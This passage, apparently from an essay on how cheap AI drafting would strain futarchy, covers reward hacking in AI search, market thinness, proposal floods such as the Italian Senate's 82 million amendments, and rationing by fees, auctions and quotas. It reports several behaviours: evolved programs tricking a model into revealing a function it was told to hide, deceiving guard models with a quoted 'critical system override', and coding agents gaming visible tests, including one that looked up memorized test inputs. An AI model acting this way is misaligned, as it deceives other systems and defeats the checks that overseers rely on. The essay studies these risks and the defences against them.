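Another problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a square grid while leaving exactly one gap in each row and column. The instructions called for a method that worked on grids of any size, but the researchers scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for every perfect-square size, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent. Those other sizes didn't count toward the score, so AlphaEvolve could get this result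 without cheating.

In two further experiments, the evolving programs could question other language models. One task was to identify a hidden mathematical function, and a program could pay to question a model that knew it. The researchers had told that model never to reveal the whole function. The best programs were those that tricked it into doing so fastest. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" answers stopped this, but the answers were often wrong.

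The other task was a logic puzzle with three doors, which hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and three guards, who followed different rules about telling the truth. AlphaEvolve soon found a pair of questions that should have won $110 every time, but winnings averaged only $83 because the questions confused the cheap language models playing the guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later versions tried deception. One told the guard that a system error required it to answer truthfully, and averaged $103. Another announced a "critical system override" and won $110 every time.

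The score rewarded whatever wording worked on the guards, so AlphaEvolve deceived them without being asked to. The same could happen in a futarchy where AI models price or review proposals, since a proposer could test wordings on similar models beforehand. The guards were deliberately cheap models, so more capable ones would probably be harder to fool.

### Repairing a score that the search exploits

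Mathematicians can often catch these tricks and run the search again. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another AlphaEvolve project, describes detecting apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or scoring defects. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". A country, however, may discover a flaw in its metric only after it has passed laws that exploit the flaw.

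Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that if the score is a weighted sum of several parts, AlphaEvolve may raise one easy part and neglect the others. The guide suggests lowering that part's weight, and says that finding suitable weights may take two or three trial runs. Hanson's broader metrics carry the same risk. A national metric that combined income, lifespan and leisure would need similar adjustments, but each trial could last for years.

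Google Cloud also advises users to keep the scoring code where the language model can't see it and to check the winners on data not used in the search. Futarchy can't hide its metric, because traders have to know what they will be paid for. Hanson's delayed-definition veto is its closest equivalent to a separate check, because a proposer can only guess at the later definition while drafting.

Another defense is to have a second AI system inspect the results. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single solution with an inflated score can take over an evolutionary search, because the system keeps producing variations on it. The paper's system, Vesper, has a separate AI agent read each scored program and exclude any that seems to exploit the scoring method.

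In a cloud-scheduling task in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a high score was a sign that a program had exploited the scoring. Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015. One exploit searched the running software for the scoring functions and tried to use them to compare candidates. The researchers discarded every result above 0.015.

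A futarchy could likewise examine any proposal with a suspiciously large predicted gain, but nobody knows the largest gain a genuine policy could achieve. A cutoff would flag some excellent reforms, and a proposer who knew the cutoff could choose a draft that scored just below it.

### How often current systems exploit a score

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often AI agents with access to software tools took improper shortcuts. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and several other models had low rates in between. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model that did not have the same reinforcement learning and had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that training a model to maximize scores may make it more likely to exploit them. But the comparison covers only one pair of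 models from one company, and the survey warns against combining rates from tests that define and detect exploits differently.

These rates can make a large search look safer than it is, because they describe single attempts. If 0.6% of drafts contain an exploit, a thousand independent drafts will include about six with exploits on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. If drafts with exploits score higher than the others, the top-scoring draft will almost always contain one. Even a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out a true rate of one in ten thousand unless someone runs tens of thousands of trials.

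*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between a score and the result it stands for. It gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each agent could see one set of tests while it worked. A second, hidden set checked whether the same features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

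The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Larger projects tended to have larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code, although project size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

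More search didn't reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero however many times the agents revised their work, and the worst gaps often grew. No search method was safest for every agent. The largest gap for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came from always keeping the version with the best visible score, while the largest for OpenCode, an open-source alternative, came from exploring several branches at once.

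Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an honest programmer who makes mistakes will also do better on tests of single features than on tests that combine them. The clearest case of cheating was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. For futarchy, though, the total gap matters more than its cause, because a draft law that raises the metric and harms everything else does the same harm whether or not its author meant to exploit the metric.

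Stronger models had smaller gaps. All the models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones were better at building software that did what the specification asked for. This is the most encouraging result here, but the agents had written instructions that described the whole task. A proposer in a futarchy might give an AI system only the metric, and even a stronger model would then have to rely on what it already knows about what people want.

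### AI-designed taxes and AI-written laws

Two projects from 2022 used AI to design economic policy before language models could do it. The AI Economist trained one AI system to set taxes while others worked and traded in a simulated economy, and rewarded the tax-setting system for a combination of equality and productivity. *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* (2024) describes the AI Economist's simulated workers as learning to specialize. DeepMind's Democratic AI trained a system to divide the proceeds of an investment game in the way that would win the most votes from the players. Those votes came closer to measuring what people wanted than a formula would, although players could vote only on what they noticed during the game.

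Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used language models for both the planner and the workers. Each of 100 simulated workers had a personality and a skill level based on US census data, and chose how many hours to work. The planner set tax rates for seven income brackets, waited for the workers to adjust, looked at the results and tried again. It reached 90% of the best achievable score when each tax year lasted 128 steps. With tax years of 8 steps, it reached 62%, because the workers hadn't finished adjusting before the rates changed.

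The planner divided each worker's utility (a number that combines income and hours worked) by that worker's income before tax, and maximized the sum of the results. The division is meant to give poorer workers more weight, but it also means the total can rise when a worker becomes worse off. Suppose a worker has a utility of 10 and an income of 50, and so adds 0.20 to the total. If a new tax makes them work less, their income might fall to 25 and their utility to 8, which would raise their contribution to 0.32.

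The planner doesn't appear to have exploited this, since Karten and colleagues report that total labor held steady. However, the search was very small, because 6,000 steps divided into tax years of 128 steps allow fewer than 50 attempts. The experiment also couldn't reveal much about harm outside the score. The researchers tracked incomes and working hours, and in one version workers' satisfaction with their taxes, but the workers had no children, parks or friendships that a tax could damage.

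In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written, the Associated Press reported. Ramiro Rosário, a council member, had asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters, and he didn't tell his colleagues how he had drafted it until after it passed. The case is weak evidence about how AI systems search, because Rosário wanted one particular policy and wasn't using a score to compare thousands of drafts.

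### How well current models search

There are also reasons to doubt that AI systems would search for policies so effectively. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that much simpler methods can keep up with evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve. On seven of the mathematical problems the paper lists, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known result by between less than 0.001% and about 1.2%.

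Mathematicians had already worked hard on many of these problems, so there may have been little left to gain. Policy probably has more room for improvement and for exploitation. If simple methods work about as well, large searches won't be limited to a few firms with special software. Competition between proposers could then remove some of the private benefits that a lone proposer would add to a proposal.

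Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better for users who were experts on the problem, and that it struggled where progress required a deep new idea. In one case, telling the system that a better solution existed led it to find much better ones. A lobbying firm that knows a tax code well might therefore get far more from the same AI system than a member of the public.

A language model may also write many drafts but explore few distinct ideas, because it settles for its first attempts or reuses familiar approaches. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones too, perhaps because different models suggest different approaches. A proposer who has a single model search for policies unaided might get only a few competent variations on existing ideas.

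The search could still be very large. A company that ran 1,000 AI agents for 20 hours would get 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years' worth from one full-time employee. But the agents would have little to check their ideas against, because nobody has a database of what a million untried laws would do.

Relying on first attempts is fairly easy to fix, because the software around a model can keep prompting it for new attempts, as AlphaEvolve does. Reusing ideas is harder to fix. If a million drafts are minor variations on a thousand ideas, the search is closer to a thousand independent draws than to a million, and in the bell-curve model the best draft would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average instead of 4.9. This may hold back the search for good policies more than the search for loopholes. In the puzzle with the three guards, AlphaEvolve already had the right strategy and got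 from $83 to $110 by rewording the same question.

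## Pricing very large numbers of proposals with limited money and attention

When drafting costs almost nothing, proposers can submit proposals much faster than traders can find the money and time to judge them. If traders divide $10 million evenly among 100 proposals, each gets $100,000, but with a million proposals each gets only $10. Putting $100,000 behind each of a million proposals would take $100 billion.

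Attention also runs short as the number of proposals grows. A thousand full-time analysts work about two million hours a year, which is 20,000 hours per proposal for 100 proposals but only two hours per proposal for a million. Crypto organizations already have a mild form of this problem. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that turnout in their votes often falls well below 10% of eligible members, and that members find it hard to judge quality when there are too many complex proposals.

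### Thin markets and mistaken approvals

Suppose that no proposal would change the metric, that a proposal passes if its price implies a gain of at least 0.3 points, and that the price in a market with $100,000 behind it is typically off by 0.1 points. If money buys independent pieces of evidence, the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the money, so the price in a market with $10 behind it would typically be off by 10 points.

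| Proposals | Money behind each | Typical price error | Useless proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | 0.1 points | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | 1 point | 3,800 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | 10 points | 488,000 |

Most of the harm here comes from spreading money more thinly across proposals. If the error stayed at 0.1 points, a million useless proposals would produce about 1,350 mistaken approvals, and raising the approval threshold from 0.3 points to a little over 0.5 would bring that back down to 0.14. With an error of 10 points, keeping mistaken approvals that low would require a threshold of about 51 points, which hardly any good policy could meet.

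The model is harsh because it treats a neglected market as a noisy one. Traders who know nothing about a law would probably expect it to do little, and few would make offers, so the gap between bids and offers would be wide. Hanson's sample threshold rises with that gap. He argues that if some markets didn't exist, the worst result would be keeping the status quo when it should change. He adds that a very thin market might still approve a bad proposal by accident, so he suggests a conservative definition of "clearly". But a proposer could narrow the gap on purpose by posting bids and offers at a high price in a market where everyone else has $10.

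Small markets can aggregate information well. Hanson cites laboratory experiments in which four traders with $4 and four minutes did so, and play-money websites where a handful of people trading every few weeks usually do too. But the experimenters gave the laboratory traders their information, while someone pricing a draft law has to read it first, and a share of $10 pays for little reading time.

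Market design can let traders use the same money on many proposals. *Quantum Markets* (Yukseloglu and Larbi, 2025) describes a trader with $1 million and an opinion on each of more than 700 proposed changes to Ethereum. In an ordinary decision market, the trader could put less than $1,500 on each. The paper's design would let the trader use the full $1 million on every one. This is safe when the organization will choose only one proposal, because the trader can then lose money on only one. If hundreds of compatible proposals can pass, the trader might owe money on all of them. The trader would also still have to form an opinion on every proposal.

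### Whether a market that decides policy can stay thin

Hanson replies that a market influencing important policies "simply cannot be very thin", because interested parties could move the price in a thin market cheaply and would therefore trade in it. If both sides have similar funds, their trades thicken the market. If one side is willing to spend much more, speculators who know this can profit easily by trading against it, which also thickens the market.

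The argument is convincing for a bank bailout. It also applies to more of the million markets than dividing the money evenly would suggest, because speculators don't have to read every proposal. They can sort proposals by price and read only those close to passing. If 1% of the million are close to passing, the same $10 million provides $1,000 for each of them.

But speculators profit only from the manipulation they find, and finding it takes time. Suppose checking a proposal takes $20 worth of time, and catching a dishonest one earns $500 from a backer who is overpaying. Checking then pays only if more than 4% of the proposals near the bar are dishonest. Below that share, traders do better not to check, so dishonest proposers face little opposition. The dishonest share would therefore tend to settle around 4%, or 400 of the 10,000 proposals near the bar. A reply to *Votes as buy orders*,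 a post on an Ethereum research forum, makes the same point about futarchy in general: if a proposal has almost no chance of passing, nobody has a reason to tie up capital opposing it, so some such proposals must succeed.

Hanson's argument therefore weakens as the stakes of each proposal shrink. A proposer who wants $20 million from the public could ask for it in one proposal, which would attract many speculators, or ask for $2,000 in each of 10,000 proposals. A $2,000 effect would be too small to detect in the national price, but it might be detectable in the smaller regional futarchies that Hanson suggests. Having a human lawyer draft 10,000 plausible local proposals would cost more than they brought in.

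### A cost that prices leave out

A futarchy could consider too many proposals even if its prices were perfectly accurate. Hanson concedes that people spend real effort watching for proposals that might threaten their interests, and that conditional prices don't reflect this effort. By the time traders compare the metric with and without a policy, people have already spent that effort, so it lowers both forecasts equally and doesn't change the difference between them.

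For example, suppose each proposal takes up $5,000 of other people's time, 1% of proposals pass, and each one that passes is worth $100,000. A million proposals then produce gains of $1 billion but cost $5 billion to consider. The country ends up $4 billion worse off, even though each adopted policy is correctly valued at a gain of $100,000. Hanson's solution is to charge a fee for making a proposal.

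### The Italian Senate's 82 million amendments

In 2015, Roberto Calderoli, a senator from Italy's opposition Northern League, submitted 82,730,460 amendments in one day to a government bill that would have replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber of regional representatives. According to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015), a computer program made them by repeatedly changing a full stop or a letter in the same sentence. The rules required a printed sheet for each amendment, which would have taken 412 tonnes of paper.

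The Senate's staff put all the amendments in order in three days, using software that was still on trial, according to Senato della Repubblica's *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (2025). Calderoli also withdrew about 10 million. Evaluating the rest was harder. Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015) records that the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, told senators on September 29 it would take about seventeen years. That is little more than six seconds per amendment, working day and night.

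Grasso refused to receive the roughly 72 million amendments that remained. He did not rule them inadmissible, which would have meant judging their content. He could have relied on their lack of handwritten signatures, but instead argued that examining so many would set a precedent for blocking parliament indefinitely. Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement objected that the ruling set no limit, so a future president with one day to spare could find 1,000 amendments too many, or 100 with only a few hours. Grasso answered that the League's 85 million amendments (his rounding) were plainly abnormal compared with Five Star's 117.

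Both had a point, since the ruling was clearly right for 82 million amendments but gave no guidance about 5,000. Many amendments also remained, because Grasso accepted the electronic ones that had already gone through committee. Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato Grasso taglia i 75 milioni di emendamenti Lega* put the remainder at about 380,000, plus 3,500 on paper.

Calderoli's program wasn't searching for good amendments, so the case shows how bulk drafting can overwhelm reviewers but not how an AI search would behave. An AI proposer's drafts would differ in substance, so grouping similar ones would help less. *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate* (Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) compared software's groupings with those made by committee staff. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the software scored 0.95 for one bill and 0.71 for another. Many of the errors on the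 second bill involved amendments with almost identical wording that deleted different numbered provisions. Similarly, changing one digit in a tax proposal could change the proposal completely. The method also compares every pair of texts, which is manageable for a few thousand amendments but would take about 500 billion comparisons for a million proposals.

### Conflicts and the order of adoption

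The day after Grasso's ruling, the order of voting became the issue. Article 1 of the bill still faced 19 secret votes, which the government might have lost. Roberto Cociancich, a senator from the governing party, had signed an amendment rewriting the whole article. Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato scontro sul canguro che cancella 19 voti segreti* reports that if this amendment passed, the other amendments would automatically be dropped. Italians call such an amendment a kangaroo because it jumps over the rest.

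In a futarchy, the number of possible outcomes grows much faster than the number of proposals. If thirty proposals can each be adopted or rejected independently, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations. Dividing $10 million evenly among markets for all of them would put about a cent in each.

Separate prices for the 30 proposals can miss what happens when they combine. A new port and a new railway might each lower the metric by 1 point if built alone, but raise it by 5 if built together. Traders who price each alone would reject both. Somebody has to propose them as a package, and AI drafting should help with that.

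Under Hanson's first-to-threshold rule, the order in which proposals are submitted can also determine which combinations remain possible. Suppose a warehouse would raise the metric by 2 points, while a clinic and a school that could share the same site would raise the metric by 3 points each. Once the warehouse is built, clearing the site would lower the metric by 3 points.

- If the clinic passes first, the school follows and the metric rises by 6.
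- If the warehouse passes first, replacing it with the clinic alone means a loss of 2 points, and the same goes for the school. Both proposals fail, and the country keeps its 2 points.
- If someone then proposes the clinic and school together, the package gains 1 point over the warehouse and passes, but the total gain is only 3.

Averaging periods don't remove the advantage of submitting early. If every proposal needs two weeks of favorable prices, one submitted an hour before its rival can become law an hour earlier. This favors proposers who keep finished drafts ready, or whose AI systems can write and screen a new one within minutes of a flood or a court ruling. Residents' groups and public agencies that consult people before drafting would usually submit later.

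Speed also weakens the competition that removes private benefits from proposals, because a rival's version without those benefits starts its two-week period later, and the original may already have paid out the money by then. Deciding in rounds, as in Buterin's design, eliminates the head start among proposals submitted in the same round.

Adopting many proposals in a short time would also make each price harder to interpret, even with the fixed decision time that Hanson recommends. If 10,000 proposals pass in a year, nearly 400 pass during an average two-week trading period, and a trader pricing one proposal would have to guess which of the others will be in force when the period ends.

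Combinatorial markets, which Hanson mentioned to Gelman, are meant for this situation. The operator keeps one joint forecast for all combinations of proposals, backed by one pool of money, instead of running a separate market for each combination. A trader who knows that a proposed port needs a proposed railway can bet on the metric if both pass, and the operator adjusts the related forecasts to match. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* adds that a trader could sell a position in a proposal before the decision without putting in more money. People directly affected by a policy might also trade as insurance, which would bring in new funds.

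A computer can store a separate number for each of a billion combinations of proposals, but not for the roughly 10³⁰ combinations that 100 proposals produce, so designers of larger markets have to assume that most proposals don't affect one another. That assumption is often true, and it makes pricing combinations practical for a few dozen major reforms with known connections. A million drafts would form about 500 billion pairs, before counting larger groups, and traders would have to find the few that matter.

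### The veto under load

Representatives face a similar flood after adoption. The delayed-definition veto works only if traders expect them to correct the metric within the year.

Suppose a policy would raise today's metric by 5 points but lower a corrected one by 3. If traders give the correction a 90% chance, they expect a loss of 2.2 points on next year's definition, and the veto succeeds. The veto fails if they give the correction less than a 62.5% chance.

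A busy legislature could easily fall below that. Between May 2001 and June 2025, the Italian Senate received 41,120 bills, of which 2,103 won final approval, or about 88 a year, according to Senato della Repubblica. If a futarchy adopted 10,000 policies a year and one in twenty exploited a different fault in the metric, representatives would have 500 faults to fix. At 88 a year, they would fix about 18% of them, even if they did nothing else. Traders would then expect the policy in the example to raise next year's metric by 3.6 points, and would be right not to veto it.

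This may be too pessimistic, because one correction can stop hundreds of policies that exploit the same fault, and representatives would presumably correct the worst faults first. Policies that exploit a glaring error would still tend to fail. The policies most likely to pass would each do too little harm to reach the top of the legislature's list. Frequent corrections would also make more work for the agencies, because Hanson requires them to publish values for every past definition on which bets are still open. After twenty years of 88 changes a year, they could be maintaining 1,760 versions of national welfare.

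Thin markets also affect the two conditions of Hanson's rule in opposite ways. A proposal passes if one market clearly favors it and a second market does not clearly veto it. A shortage of informed traders in the first market therefore tends to protect the status quo, while a shortage in the second protects the proposal. A proposer can fund the first market, but somebody else has to find the flaw in the proposal, predict the legislature's response and fund the second.

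### AI traders and reviewers

AI can check proposals as well as write them. If an AI system could check a proposal for $1 instead of $20, checking a million would cost $1 million. In the earlier example, checking for dishonest proposals would be worth the cost if they made up more than 0.2% of those near the bar, down from 4%.

AI systems now forecast well enough that using them to price proposals is realistic. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Chance could easily explain the summer 2026 gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate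 benchmark.

Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, so most of the benefit came from knowing which ten to use. A market should gradually sort good bots from bad ones, as good traders win money from bad traders. This can happen quickly on tournament questions that settle within months, but a bad bot could keep trading for a very long time in a market on how a law affects welfare over twenty years.

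A newly submitted proposal is unusually hard to forecast because it has no price to start from. *The copier line* examines 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and finds that 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. A bot that adds little to an existing price might still be useful where no price exists, but this result can't show how useful.

DAO-AI, a system built by Capponi and colleagues, is closer to a proposal reviewer. They tested it on 3,383 past proposals from eight crypto organizations, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido. For each proposal, it collects the text, the forum discussion, the voting pattern and the market's reaction over a few days. A language model then picks the option it predicts will maximize the organization's long-term growth and writes a justification.

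Capponi and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's choices agreed strongly with members' actual votes. The study didn't test whether the chosen options turned out well, so a reviewer that copied the members' mistakes would score highly. The reviewer also had evidence of what people thought, including the sentiment in forum discussions and which side was ahead in the vote. Most of a million new drafts would have no discussion or votes, so an AI reviewer would have to work from the text alone.

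Proposers could still test their drafts on similar models before submitting them. Traders could make this harder by using several models and keeping some private.

Better AI traders would bring prices closer to the metric, without changing what the metric leaves out. In the earlier model with market errors, removing those errors would increase the value of the highest-priced draft out of a million from 2.8 points to 3.4, but the official figures would still show twice the actual improvement. In the roads and parks example, more accurate traders would be more certain that the next transfer to roads should pass.

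An AI reviewer could look for the damage to the parks instead. Traders would pay for that information only if they expected representatives to change the metric, so the representatives would probably have to employ such reviewers themselves. The reviewers could list a thousand suspected faults overnight, but the representatives would still have to debate and vote on each correction.

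## Rationing proposals by fee, auction, quota or lottery

The simplest response to a flood of proposals is to consider fewer. If a futarchy takes up one proposal a day and gives traders two weeks to price each, only 14 markets are open at once, and $10 million of traders' money comes to about $700,000 per market. In the earlier model of price errors, the typical error is then under 0.04 points, compared with 10 points when traders spread the same money over a million proposals.

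Whether rationing also narrows the gap between the metric and value depends on which proposals get through and how much proposers search before the rule applies.

### Fees

Hanson's 2007 text includes a sample fee of $100,000, which the government pays back ten times over if it approves the proposal. A successful proposer ends up $900,000 ahead and an unsuccessful one $100,000 behind. Someone with no other interest in the policy therefore breaks even when the chance of approval, p, is 10%:

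p × $1,000,000 = $100,000

How confident a proposer needs to be depends on the refund multiple, not the size of the fee, since a $1,000 fee with the same tenfold refund also breaks even at 10%. A larger fee means the proposer has to risk more money.

Gelman objects that a $100,000 fee would shut out many people, but this is less of a problem for promising proposals. At a 50% chance of approval, paying the fee earns $400,000 on average, so an investor should be willing to fund one. But investors would choose proposals by their chance of approval, which depends on the metric. A commenter on *Questions about Futarchy* suggested petitions instead, with a minimum number of signatures before a policy is considered. Signatures don't require wealth, and AI can't increase the number of citizens, though petitions favor groups that are already organized.

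The fee encourages people to submit whatever will pass the market. Backers of a river cleanup that would improve people's lives without raising the metric would not pay $100,000 to propose it. A law that turned unpaid childcare into paid work would raise GDP, so its backers could expect to collect $900,000. The fee saves traders from reading hopeless drafts, but the market would have rejected those anyway.

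A proposer who would profit from a policy will accept a lower chance of its passing. Someone who would make $9 million from the policy itself receives $10 million in all if it passes, so they break even at a 1% chance. Proposals that reach the market with little chance of passing will therefore tend to come from people who would profit from them. A plain fee with no refund would make this worse, because people who would gain little personally from a good policy would have no financial reason to pay it.

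With AI, the tenfold refund could attract proposals instead of limiting them. A proposer who can predict prices well will submit only drafts that are almost certain to pass. In the earlier bell-curve model, half of all random drafts would pass an accurate market. If proposers found and submitted the 500,000 passing drafts in a pool of a million, the government would owe them $450 billion more than they had paid in fees. They would also have a reason to split one policy into ten and collect ten rewards, as long as each part could pass. A smaller multiple would help, since proposers whose submissions pass 90% of the time break even with a refund of only 1.11 times the fee. Paying a share of the estimated gain, as Hanson later suggested, would remove the reward for splitting.

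A fee works best as a charge for other people's time. In the earlier example, each proposal took up $5,000 of other people's time and had a 1% chance of passing and adding $100,000, so its expected benefit was $1,000. With a nonrefundable fee of $5,000, nobody would submit it for that benefit, even if they could keep all of it. A proposal with a 20% chance of adding $100,000 would still be worth submitting to someone who kept at least a quarter of the gain.

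A flat fee also discourages proposers from dividing a large grab into small ones. Someone who split a $20 million grab of public money into 10,000 requests of $2,000 would lose money on every request if each cost $5,000 to submit. The same fee would block honest requests for $2,000. A reply to *Votes as buy orders* suggests a fee of 1% of the funds requested, which is easier on small proposals but doesn't discourage splitting, since the fees on the $20 million would total $200,000 either way. Proposals that request no money, such as one for a monopoly license, would also incur no fee.

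The same reply suggests a betting filter. Anyone could bet that a proposal will fail, at odds that imply at least a 95% chance of failure, and the proposal would go to a vote only if someone took the other side of every open bet. If opponents risked $95,000 to win $5,000, backers would have to put up $5,000 and would break even at a 5% chance of passing. The amount backers must put up grows with the amount bet against the proposal, which is sensible when people read the proposals. With a million proposals, many would attract no bets because nobody had read them, although a bot could bet against all of them by default.

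### Letting markets lower the fee

Hanson doesn't claim that $100,000 is the right amount. In his scheme, the most basic rules could set a $10 million fee, and anyone who paid it could propose a new set of rules with a fee of $10,000. Traders would approve the change if they expected the extra proposals to raise national welfare on average.

Having traders judge the fee has an advantage over having them judge proposals one at a time. The price of a single proposal leaves out the time people spend considering it. When traders judge a lower fee, they compare a country that has to watch thousands of proposals with one that doesn't, so they can count that time as far as the metric does. GDP would reflect working hours lost to reading proposals but not lost evenings.

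The traders would still judge the lower fee by the same metric they use for the proposals. In the earlier pool, the average draft lowers value by 2 points and the metric's errors average zero. If the $10 million fee kept out all of these drafts and the $10,000 fee let in a million, the market would approve about 79,000 of them under the lower fee. Together, those approved would raise the metric by about 50,000 points but lower value by about 54,000. Traders who foresaw this would bet in favor of the lower fee, because they are paid for forecasting the rise in the metric.

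Hanson's other safeguards might not help. A lower fee doesn't change how anyone defines or measures welfare, so a court would have no reason to invalidate it. The delayed-definition veto would still depend on how quickly representatives repaired the metric. Somebody could later pay the $10 million to propose restoring the old fee, but traders would forecast a lower metric under that fee and reject the proposal too.

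This doesn't justify high fees everywhere. If the average draft is harmless, as in the first model, a million compatible drafts would produce a net gain in value of about 282,000 points, and traders would be right to let them in. But the metric rises whether or not the average draft is harmless, so representatives can't use its forecasts to determine which kind of pool they have. A constitution could let representatives set the fee, since they have at least some reason to care about the difference.

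### Auctioning places on the agenda

In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson prefers to auction regular slots on the agenda, perhaps one a week or one a day, as long as people can express the metric in money. This fixes the number of proposals and lets the price of a slot adjust to demand.

A bidder for a proposal slot will pay up to the chance of approval times what they would gain from approval. Suppose one bidder proposes a tax reform worth $15 million to the country, and a construction firm proposes a building program worth $3 million to the country that also brings the firm $6 million in profit. Both are almost certain to pass, and successful proposers receive a third of the estimated gain to the country. The reformer will bid up to $5 million. The firm will bid up to $7 million, so it wins the slot and pays a little over $5 million. The reformer would win only if proposers received more than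 half of the estimated gain.

Losing one auction does the reformer little harm, because they can bid again the next day. If only a few people have lucrative favors to propose, the reformer will not wait long to win. AI search could make that wait much longer by giving firms a steady supply of new favors to propose.

Auctioning proposal slots can help a lot when bids follow the price signal. The table uses the harmful pool again and assumes that a million drafts compete for 365 slots a year.

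| Rule | Drafts adopted | Average value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationing | about 79,000 | −0.68 | about −54,000 |
| Auction, with bids that follow the predicted gain in the metric | 365 | +0.57 | about +210 |
| Auction among drafts that would pass, with bids that follow unrelated private gains | 365 | −0.68 | about −250 |

When bidders base their bids on the predicted gain, only drafts that raise the metric by about 2.8 points or more win slots. That cutoff is above the 2 points needed for this pool, so the auction compensates for a market threshold that is too low. When bidders base their bids on private gains, the auction limits the number of harmful laws but not the harm each one does. The results would be even worse if the private gains came at the public's expense.

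This benefit depends on the errors following a bell curve. If the metric has large loopholes, the highest bidders will mostly be people who have found one, and the average winning draft will lower value by nearly the full 2 points.

Hanson noticed another problem with regular slots. If traders expect a rejected proposal to return and pass a week later, they will forecast nearly the same outcome whether or not it passes today, and the small difference may keep it from passing. Hanson's solution is to first propose a commitment not to adopt the policy for a long time if the policy fails in the next round. This should produce a clear price difference for the commitment, and then for the policy once the commitment is in force, but the proposer has to win two slots.

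A firm could also buy slots to keep other people's proposals off the agenda. If the construction firm earned its $6 million evenly over 30 days, it could afford up to $200,000 a day to stop anyone from proposing a repeal. That wouldn't be enough if a slot cost $5 million, but it might be in a small regional futarchy where few people bid.

### Bidding on the decision itself

Another way to use an auction is to let people bid on the outcome. *Governance mixing auctions and futarchy*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, concerns a scheme for organizations with a traded token. Each participant submits three numbers: how much they would pay to have the proposal accepted (negative if they oppose it), and their forecasts of the token's price if the organization accepts it and if it doesn't. The organization averages each number and accepts the proposal if

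B + A² > D²

where B is the average bid, A is the average forecast with acceptance and D is the average forecast without it. If people expect the token to be worth $1.00 with a donation to charity and $1.02 without it, the donation needs an average bid above 0.04, because 1.02² − 1.00² is 0.0404. An ordinary asset futarchy would reject any donation that lowered the token's price.

The scheme then charges people in proportion to the square of their forecast error. Anyone whose bid changes the result also pays for the harm this does to everyone else. So a firm could bid heavily for a wasteful contract, but would have to cover other people's losses.

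This brings some of what the metric leaves out into the decision, although people with more money have more say. Its main weakness is that it averages everyone's forecasts equally, whereas a market gives more weight to people who are willing to bet more. Someone replying in the forum discussion asked whether joining would still be worthwhile when token prices have no upper limit, since the original theory assumed a measure between 0 and 1. They also asked why anyone would submit a proposal that is unlikely to succeed if people have to pay for their errors even when the proposal fails.

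The scheme doesn't ration proposals or reduce private search. It also requires every participant to put a value on every proposal, which would be far too much work with a million drafts. It would fit better at the end, after some other rule had reduced the list to a handful.

### Quotas and private search

A quota limits how many proposals each person can submit, or how many go to the market in total. Suppose ten proposers each have an AI system write and screen 100,000 drafts, and a quota allows them one submission each. If their screening accurately predicts the metric, each submits their highest-scoring draft. The best of these ten is also the best of the whole million, so the same draft wins as if they had submitted all of them.

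In the earlier bell-curve model, that draft raises the metric by 6.9 points but value by only 3.4, with or without the quota. If the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, the winning draft still has almost no value. The quota saves traders from pricing 999,990 drafts, but proposers still optimize the winner just as hard.

A quota limits how many proposals the government can adopt. In the harmful pool, where open submissions did so much damage, the ten submissions allowed under the quota would each raise the metric by about 4.2 points and value by about 1.1. If all ten are compatible, value would rise by about 11 points in total. In the harmless pool, the quota would give up most of the 282,000-point gain. A quota is therefore most justified when most drafts that barely pass are bad.

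Inaccurate screening weakens the search. The next table uses the harmless pool again and shows how the market's best choice from ten submissions changes with how closely the proposers' private scores match the metric.

| Correlation between private scores and the metric | Gain in the metric | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
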